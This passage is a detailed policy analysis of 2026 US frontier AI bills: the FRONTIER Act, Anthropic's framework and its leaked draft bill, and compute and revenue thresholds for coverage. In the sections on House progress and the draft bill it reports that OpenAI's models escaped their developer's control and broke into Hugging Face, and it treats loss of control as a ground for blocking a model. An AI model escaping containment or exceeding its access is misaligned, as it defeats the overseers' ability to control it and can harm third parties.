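| Emergency suspension of a model | No such power | Secretary of Commerce |
| Preemption | State laws on model development, for three years | Three subjects, with no expiry date |

Between the draft and the bill, the sponsors extended coverage to developers with little revenue, and extended the framework and audit requirements to companies that spend heavily before they have large sales. They also dropped the most demanding check, review by a licensed verifier, for middle-sized developers. A company with $2 billion in revenue last year and $6 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed a licensed verifier under the draft, but would need only a compliance auditor under the bill.

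The cyber-weapon clause narrows a gap that New York and Illinois copied from California. If a criminal gang used a model's help to build a cyber weapon, and that help was not publicly available, the resulting harm could count as catastrophic even though people directed the attack.

### Reactions

OpenAI welcomed the draft in July but said little about its thresholds. In September, Lehane asked for capability-based regulation, which would need a different coverage rule from the one in either text. The other large developers do not seem to have taken a public position on the tiers, though Anthropic was circulating a rival bill by October.

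The bill's published endorsements also include none from a company that trains frontier models. All ten in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, come from advocates, researchers and policy groups. The list doesn't show what developers told the sponsors in private during seven weeks of consultation.

Safety groups objected to the June draft mainly because of preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the current minimum for state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission also found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

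Some of these critics supported the July bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supported it but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. That concern is justified, because the bill would give developers at least a year to publish their frameworks, but its preemption clause has no such delay. ARI was less enthusiastic in its statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

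### Progress in the House

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

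## Anthropic's 2026 framework and its leaked draft bill

Within a week of the Obernolte-Trahan discussion draft, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework (June 2026), a federal plan that, unlike OpenAI's, contained numbers. The framework mainly sets out duties for frontier developers. It also lists public investments that would make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching critical software faster. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic presented it as the framework in legislative form, but it would have given the government less power over a dangerous model than the framework had suggested.

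### Whom the framework would cover

Anthropic proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory with no sales could therefore be covered if it spends enough on research.

The compute figure is a tenth of California's and about 32 times the compute used to train GPT-3. It matches the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, objected to the figure. Anthropic had hinted at a lower figure in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 but warned that 10^26 might miss some powerful models. It based the new thresholds on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, but did not publish its reasoning for the compute figure.

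Anthropic uses the same revenue figure as the state laws but counts only revenue from AI. This exempts a bank that has trained one large model for its own use. But suppose a software company earns $2 billion a year from subscriptions, adds an AI assistant to all of them without raising the price, and spends $400 million on AI research. Whether the framework covers the company depends on how much of the $2 billion comes from the assistant, and Anthropic gives no rule for working that out.

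The framework has no lower tier. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $300 million in AI revenue and spends $700 million on research has basic duties in California but would have none under the framework. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether affiliates' revenue counts or what happens when a company modifies somebody else's model, both of which California legislators had to settle.

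Anthropic introduces its coverage rule as applying to models with capabilities strong enough to pose catastrophic risks, but the rule does not measure capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. It does not say whether this would replace the compute threshold or be used alongside it.

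A capability threshold would be hardest to apply to a small laboratory with a dangerous model, which is where it would be most useful. The framework's outside evaluators examine only developers that are already covered. Someone else would have to test the models of a laboratory far below 10^25 operations, because the laboratory would have the incentive not to test that Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about.

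Anthropic also wants a government agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia and civil society. In 2024 it asked that California officials be allowed to raise the thresholds but not lower them, and the FRONTIER Act has that restriction. The framework doesn't, so an agency that found dangerous models below 10^25 could presumably recommend a lower threshold. Anthropic doesn't say clearly whether the agency could make the change itself, only that rulemaking could "potentially" play a broader role, with safeguards against too much discretion.

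### Four risks and the duties attached to them

The framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three. Anthropic's 2025 proposal left out cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, and the 2026 list appears to include them. But Anthropic also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which excludes such attacks. If Congress copied SB 53's definition word for word, developers would have to test their models for hacking ability but could argue that a criminal gang's use of that ability was not a catastrophic risk.

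Covered developers would write, publish and follow a safety framework, and certify every year that they were complying. They would publish a system card when they released a model that was materially more capable than their earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. They would report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

The main addition to the 2025 proposal is a risk report, due at least every six months, on the overall danger from the company's models. It would cover any model used only inside the company that was substantially riskier than those it sells. Under Anthropic's standard, a reader of the public version should reach about the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all of the company's information. Anthropic's current internal policy requires similar reports.

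Security against theft, also left out in 2025, is now a separate duty. Developers would have to protect model weights and training systems from outsiders and their own staff, test those defences regularly, and tell the government what kinds of weaknesses they found.

Within six months of enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then state in a published review whether it disagrees with the company about the danger. This goes well beyond the compliance audit in Illinois.

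Anthropic admits that a mature supply of such evaluators does not exist. It also foresees "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggests remedies including government ratings for evaluators, random assignment of the best ones in high-stakes cases, a common industry fund to pay them, and possibly licences. A government agency might eventually evaluate companies itself.

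Penalties would grow with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. Anthropic gives no percentage, but even a small one would change the incentives for the largest companies. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 1 percent fine would be $200 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### Options for blocking a model

Anthropic wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offered a range of options and did not commit itself to one. In the most detailed of them, a government agency would read the company's reports and the evaluator's review, and could act on any of four findings:

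- The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The rule on time and access is probably the most practical part of this. If a company kept its evaluator away from its best model, the agency could block the release of the next one without proving that either model was dangerous.

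Anthropic paired these powers with possible limits. The agency might have to sue instead of acting directly. In an emergency, it could perhaps issue a provisional order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. It might have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, whoever made them. It might also be barred from acting on its own opinion of the risk. Under that last limit, an evaluator who missed a danger, or played it down to keep a client, would leave the agency with no grounds to intervene.

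### Why Anthropic said transparency was no longer enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* with the framework. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says disclosure was the better choice because it would produce evidence for more precise rules later.

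Amodei thinks that evidence has now arrived. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and possibly serious risks from models acting on their own. He compares frontier models to airliners, which must undergo technical testing and meet safety standards. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. He writes that stricter rules may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

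In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under that proposal, California could have acted before a catastrophe only if a company neglected its protocol, lied about it or created an imminent risk. The 2026 blocking option reverses that position, since a significant risk would be enough to justify blocking, even if the catastrophe was not imminent and the company had fully followed its own safety framework.

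The reversal is easier to defend than it looks, because Anthropic explicitly presented its 2024 position as temporary. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years. The framework appeared a little under two years later. It also keeps some of Anthropic's earlier caution about regulators, since the agency would not write technical standards for safe models and might not be allowed to rely on its own view of the risk.

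But the condition Anthropic set in 2024 was better knowledge, and that has only partly come about. The framework still describes the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline. Amodei argues more from the growing danger than from any improvement in the tests. His argument is reasonable, because waiting for good tests makes less sense when the models can already do serious damage. Evaluators would still have to make judgements that Anthropic found "far more ambiguous" than expected when it applied its own safety levels.

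Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would prompt new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing, but the accusation in October was nearly the opposite.

### The draft bill

Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been quietly pitching a draft bill on Capitol Hill. Anthropic confirmed this, and a spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

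The document is 37 pages long and unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the findings section is empty, the penalty amounts are in brackets or blank, and the word "Anthropic" never appears. The header on each page marks the draft as privileged and confidential and gives the date of the last edit as September 29, the day Amodei signed the White House Accord.

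The draft keeps the framework's threshold of 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. As in SB 53, the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Rijo also reports a $500 million revenue test and two tiers of developers, where the framework had only one. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^25 operations is a "frontier developer". A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^25 operations would therefore qualify, although neither the June framework nor SB 53 would cover it.

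The Department of Commerce would be the regulator. Outside evaluators would register with it and assess the developers and their models every 180 days. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

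To stop the model, Commerce would then have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order, which would initially last 45 days. The judge could grant one only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, points out that no other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

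The draft uses the same numbers as SB 53's harm threshold, but for a different purpose. California uses them to determine which dangers a company must plan for, so a lower number makes the company plan for more. A threshold that is reasonable for planning can be far too high for deciding when a judge may stop a release, which is how the draft uses it, especially since the draft also replaces California's word "material" with "imminent".

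Suppose evaluators find that a model gives expert help with a deadly pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to get around, but nobody knows of a group trying to use it. Under the option in the June framework, the agency could act, because the risk is significant. Under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, and it might well fail. By the time a known group was using the model, an order could be too late.

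陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, observes that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident would have met the threshold. That includes the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped their developer's control. The draft would not let Commerce suspend a model after such an event unless it could also show that something far worse was about to happen. This is a weakness, even though a power meant for catastrophes should not apply to every incident.

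### Where the draft departs from the framework

| Subject | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^25 operations, including later modifications |
| Size test | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year; one tier | $500 million revenue test; two tiers |
| Risks that can justify blocking | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
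| Level of risk | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Blocking because an evaluation was missing or inadequate | Possible | Not possible |
| Who decides | Left open: an agency, or a court at its request | A federal court, at the request of Commerce |
| Evaluators | Independent; licensing, ratings and random assignment suggested | Registered, but without licences or official standards |
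| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Who can strengthen the rules | Agency reviews coverage yearly and may write some rules | Congress |
| State law | No preemption without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework | Preempts rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

The court order is consistent with Anthropic's position in June, when it listed lawsuits as one possible safeguard. Automated research is missing from the grounds for blocking, but this doesn't matter very much, since Anthropic was worried about it mainly because it makes the other three risks worse.

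The draft bill would let private evaluators certify themselves, whereas Amodei had described them in June as organisations that the government would authorise, inspect and hold to certain standards. Under the draft, an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk would only alert Commerce, which would then have to build its own case. The framework had treated such a finding as itself a reason for the agency to act.

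The two documents conflict most clearly on preemption. In June Anthropic opposed any preemption unless Congress enacted a federal regime that met or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it wanted preemption to cover only the specific functions Congress had chosen to take over, and it wanted courts to resolve doubts in favour of the states.

The draft is roughly consistent with the second half of that promise. It would preempt state law on subjects close to the ones Anthropic named in June, while leaving in place state laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. But it does not meet the first half, because its self-certified evaluators and narrower blocking power do not match the framework's strongest measures. By Anthropic's own test, the bill therefore did not justify displacing any state law.

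### The critics

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) made the fullest case against the draft. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Almost none of his case concerned coverage. The draft's compute threshold was stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, but broad coverage achieves little if the government has few powers over the companies covered.

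Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that, without licences or standards, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on payment that depends on results does not solve this, because an evaluator could still lose clients to a more lenient competitor. If it had three clients who each paid $5 million a year, losing one would cut its income by a third. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed verifiers, but only for its top tier.

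Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments for one of that bill's sponsors in 2024 and was now general counsel at Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected mainly to its rules for the court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

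That omission may not be serious, because Commerce would have to prove an imminent risk of mass harm to win, and a judge who accepted that proof would be unlikely to ignore the risk. The lack of deference is the bigger problem. Few judges know how to interpret the results of a biological weapons evaluation, yet the draft would require a judge to weigh those results afresh, in an emergency, against the views of the developer's own experts.

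Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are under existing law. According to Hashim, the draft's preemption clause, unlike the FRONTIER Act's, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Since the states and every other federal agency would be excluded, only Commerce could petition for an order. Calvin's claim is plausible, though nobody can be sure how often state courts would grant such orders today.

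The FRONTIER Act is closer to the draft on this subject than the criticism suggests. Both require an imminent catastrophic risk, limit a provisional order to 45 days, and stop other federal officials from restricting a model on those grounds. The important difference is that under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue the order and defend it afterwards.

Hashim also complained that the rules would be too rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told him that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can change over time. This seems right, and it is especially awkward for Anthropic, which had argued for the June framework on the grounds that legislation moves too slowly for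 AI. One of its co-founders, Jack Clark, had also recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year.

Hashim did think the draft had good provisions on companies' security, and that it dealt with containment failures and automated AI research in ways the FRONTIER Act did not.

He attributed the weaknesses to Anthropic's recent history. The company had been the target of what he called a capricious executive branch, and he thought it was now trying to protect itself. The June export-control order against Anthropic makes this believable, as does the company's court case against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. But the evidence is circumstantial. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, who had no such history, also wanted to stop other officials from suspending models.

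陈 suspected a different motive, arguing that established companies could adapt to the rules most cheaply, while newcomers would face high costs to compete with them. The size test weakens that argument as long as the costly duties begin at $500 million in revenue, because a newcomer would pay for them only once it had become a large business.

### Anthropic's reply and what followed

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill. He said the draft was meant for discussion and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that the bill represented the framework's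 proposals.

Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to bring it closer to the framework. Anthropic would make clearer that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its models. That would remove the worst combination in the draft, in which the federal government would set no standards for evaluators and states could not set their own. He said some preemption was politically necessary because some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limits on regulation.

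He conceded less on blocking. He argued that halting a model is a substantial power and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He added that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, officials could still freeze a model as they had frozen Anthropic's in June, and the ban on suspensions by other agencies would limit the government less than both its critics and its supporters assumed. A final text would have to settle whether those powers still apply.

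Cimino compared the procedure with how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied that in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. Mowshowitz wanted the same for AI, with the model suspended before the case is argued, because some mistakes with frontier models could not be undone. The evaluator the laboratory picked would also probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

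Cimino correctly said that Anthropic had taken the harm threshold from California law, and he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it. He did not address the draft's use of the threshold for a different purpose.

Anthropic next released an outline of principles rather than a corrected bill. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei published the outline on November 30 as the second part of a September essay on slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already begun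 working with some voluntarily.

Embedding evaluators in a company would partly address Bullock's objection, because they would find it harder to miss a danger, or to pretend they missed it, after months there than after a short visit. Fully addressing it would also require someone other than the company to choose and pay the evaluators.

A week later, replying to a critic on X, Amodei admitted two mistakes with the October draft. Anthropic should not have made it look like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese report that includes a translation of the post. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation and promised that it would support all five elements in state and federal bills.

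Amodei also wrote that federal law should mainly set a floor for state laws, not a ceiling. This would leave states more power than the June framework, which would have let a strong federal law displace state rules on testing and reporting. With a federal floor, Illinois could keep and expand its audit requirements regardless of what Congress did.

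## Which developers each formula would cover

By late 2026, legislators and Anthropic had produced five main formulas for deciding which developers a frontier AI law covers.

| Formula | Model test | Money test | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing for that model | Both |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Compute, cost and evaluations, without figures | Examples of about $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending | Unclear |
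| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in gross revenue last year | Compute alone for basic duties, both for the rest |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending (middle tier), or $5 billion and $10 billion (top tier) | Compute alone for basic duties, everything for the upper tiers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Over 10^25 operations | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Compute plus either money condition |

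The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 adds a lower tier based on compute alone.

### Four invented developers

Suppose each developer below has had constant revenue and spending for three years, and computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. That price is roughly realistic for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which would cost $36 million at that price, and Dario Amodei has said it cost a few tens of millions.

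| | Research laboratory | Software company | Giant | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $700 million, $60 million of it from AI | $60 billion, $20 billion of it from AI | $5 million |
| Annual AI research spending | $2 billion | $150 million | $30 billion | $10 million |
| Largest model | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^24, with dangerous biological abilities |
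| SB 1047 | All duties | None | All duties | None |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Covered if spending alone is enough | Depends on the missing compute figure | Covered | None |
| SB 53 | Basic duties | None | All duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Middle tier | None | Top tier | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All duties | None | All duties | None |

The formulas give the most different results for the laboratory. It has only basic duties under SB 53, which does not count its research budget, but every duty under Anthropic's 2026 formula, because a developer can qualify by either revenue or spending. If that formula required both, the laboratory would have no duties under it.

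The laboratory reaches the FRONTIER Act's middle tier only because the bill adds up three years of revenue, which comes to $60 million. The June draft of the same legislation required $50 million in a single year, so the laboratory would have had no duties under it. But if the laboratory had started selling its model only last year, its three-year revenue would be $20 million, and it would drop to the bottom tier despite having spent $6 billion.

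The laboratory's duties could also depend on who owns it. If a technology giant controlled the laboratory, SB 53 would count the giant's revenue and the laboratory would have every duty. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that the affiliates whose revenue counts could also include major investors, which would matter to many start-ups. But the statute defines affiliates by control, which a minority investor usually lacks.

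For the software company, the kind of revenue matters most. Its model is above Anthropic's 10^25 threshold, but it earns too little from AI to be covered. If Anthropic had used gross revenue, as California does, the software company would have every duty. The Saudi oil company Aramco is a real counterpart. Epoch AI estimates that its Metabrain model took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Under a gross revenue test, Aramco's oil sales would count as evidence that it was a major AI developer.

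If the software company then spent another $200 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would become a large frontier developer under SB 53. It would have basic duties under the FRONTIER Act, since its AI spending over 36 months would be about $650 million. It would still have no duties under Anthropic's 2026 formula, even though that formula has the lowest compute threshold.

The small firm meets none of the conditions in any formula, so changing "and" to "or" would not make any formula cover it. A capability test like the one Hassabis proposed might cover the firm, but only if someone tested its model.

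### How many developers are above the thresholds

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 operations, made by 12 developers. It estimated that only two were above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and its likely range starts at half of California's threshold. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's more recent summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

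These counts are minimums. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models at the 10^25 level. Many companies publish too little for its researchers to calculate compute directly, so they infer it from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, they put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but if that estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the model is above 10^26. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most capable systems are also the least transparent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up a technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

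*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts rapid growth in the number of large models. By the end of 2028, it projects 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. The forecast assumes that the total computing power available for AI will grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 percent of it will go to training models for release. It divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

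Other assumptions give very different totals. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 in its median scenario, 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030 the range is 61 to 528. The median scenario assumes that developers release 18 percent more notable models each year, but according to Stanford HAI they released fewer in 2025 than in 2024, which is a reason to lean towards the lower figures.

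A law applies to developers, however, and there are far fewer developers than models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list average just under three per developer. If that ratio held, Kumar and Manning's range for 10^25 would mean roughly 40 to 110 developers worldwide by the end of 2028, some of them in China and Europe. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* names only five laboratories at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and those of Meta and SpaceX.

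### Would 10^25 sweep in start-ups?

David Sacks raised this objection on X on October 17, 2026, the day after Anthropic's draft bill leaked. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

He has a point about the draft's lower tier. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a start-up could reach 10^25 operations for $10 million, which one good funding round could cover. Mistral and Inflection, both start-ups, appear on Epoch AI's list. The price will also fall. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, and a model at 10^25 already uses only a fiftieth of the training compute of the largest known one.

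Sacks's "most of Silicon Valley" is still a large exaggeration if the law covers only companies that train such models themselves. Around 100 developers worldwide would be a lot for a regulator to supervise, but Silicon Valley has thousands of start-ups, and most of them build on other companies' models. His claim would be much closer to the truth if the final text also covered companies that fine-tune a large model they didn't train. Kumar and Manning cite this possibility as one reason their own counts could be too low. A federal bill with a 10^25 threshold would need wording as careful as SB 53's to exclude those companies.

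Sacks's objection mostly fails against the June framework, because the framework's financial conditions exempt nearly all start-ups. Anthropic could therefore answer him by restoring those conditions to the draft's lower tier. It could also keep that tier but require only a short report from the developers it covers.

The lowest tiers of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are also defined by compute alone. Their threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times higher, so the same complaint will apply to them later, when a run of that size costs what a run of 10^25 operations costs now.

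### Would the thresholds miss dangerous cheap models?

The opposite objection, that compute thresholds miss some capable models, is harder to answer. DeepSeek-V3 falls below every compute figure in the table, but it was still near the state of the art in August 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

DeepSeek-V3 also gives a rough idea of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and was at least as capable with a seventh of the compute, a threefold fall each year. Two models from different companies are weak evidence, and GPT-4 may not have been trained as efficiently as it could have been at the time. Other figures are much steeper, but they measure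 the cost of running a model rather than training one. Epoch AI found, for example, that this cost falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for a fixed level of performance.

If the compute needed to match Grok-3 fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could have matched it with fewer than 10^26 operations by about the middle of 2026, and could do so with fewer than 10^25 in 2028. If the required compute only halved each year, those dates would move to 2027 and 2030. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore add roughly two or three years before a developer could match Grok-3 while staying below the threshold.

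Developers can also stay under a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model more computing power when it answers. None of the formulas counts the computing power used to answer questions.

A much lower threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also cover many more low-risk developers. *An International Agreement* proposes a ban on training above 10^24 operations, and estimates that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that level in mid-2025. A threshold there would cover the hypothetical small firm, along with dozens of developers whose models pose little danger. Epoch AI counts at least 324 models that would meet a threshold of 10^23, the level a specialised biology model might reach.

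The best argument for the higher thresholds is that they give governments early warning. A new dangerous ability will usually appear first in one of the largest models, whose developer has to test for it and report it. Cheaper models will gain the same ability a year or more later, and governments can use that time to screen DNA orders or patch software. Early warning doesn't help with an ability that appears first in a small specialised model, and it doesn't restrain the small firms that the thresholds exempt.

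Some models will escape regulation however low the threshold is. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, beat leading American models in some coding tests, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* notes that American regulators cannot directly control such a release. Sacks took this as an argument against American approval rules, but it is at least as good an argument for the public defences that Anthropic and OpenAI both want governments to fund.

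### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

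Amodei replied that Anthropic's proposals slow down frontier companies and spare smaller ones. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks responded in August 2026 that any regulatory agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China.

The comparison above supports Amodei on small companies, since neither the small firm nor the software company would have any duties under his 2026 formula, but it supports him much less on the research laboratory. A newcomer with little revenue and $2 billion a year to spend is the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear, and Anthropic's formula would give it every duty, whereas SB 53 would give it only the basic ones. There is a good safety reason to cover the laboratory, because its models are no safer if it doesn't sell them, but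 this means the formula doesn't exempt newcomers of this kind.

If the duties cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.5 percent of the laboratory's research budget and 2 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million. It would be less than 0.02 percent of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. This very uneven burden is the strongest part of the charge of regulatory capture. But the burden is too small to keep a serious competitor out of the market, and the framework's fines, which rise with global revenue, would fall more heavily on Anthropic.

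Delays could harm a new developer more than the cost of complying. Under one option in the framework, an agency could bar further releases by a company that has no outside evaluator. If the few good evaluators were already working for the largest laboratories, a newcomer might be unable to hire one even if it had the money. Government evaluators, or a rule that pauses the deadline when no evaluator is available, would solve most of this problem.

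Kahn thinks the capture argument is weak. Large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because frontier AI had about five leading competitors before any federal law existed. But it does show that large companies' advantage in compliance costs is a weak reason to have no rules.

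Hashim also thinks the leaked draft serves Anthropic's business interests, but because it is too weak rather than too strict. Both accusations can be true, since a company could want rules that are strict for its rivals and lenient for itself. The coverage formulas alone are poor evidence for either accusation.

### Rules for changing the thresholds

Compute is growing fivefold a year, so any of these figures will soon be out of date. The power to change them therefore matters nearly as much as the figures themselves.

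| Law or proposal | Who changes the thresholds | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
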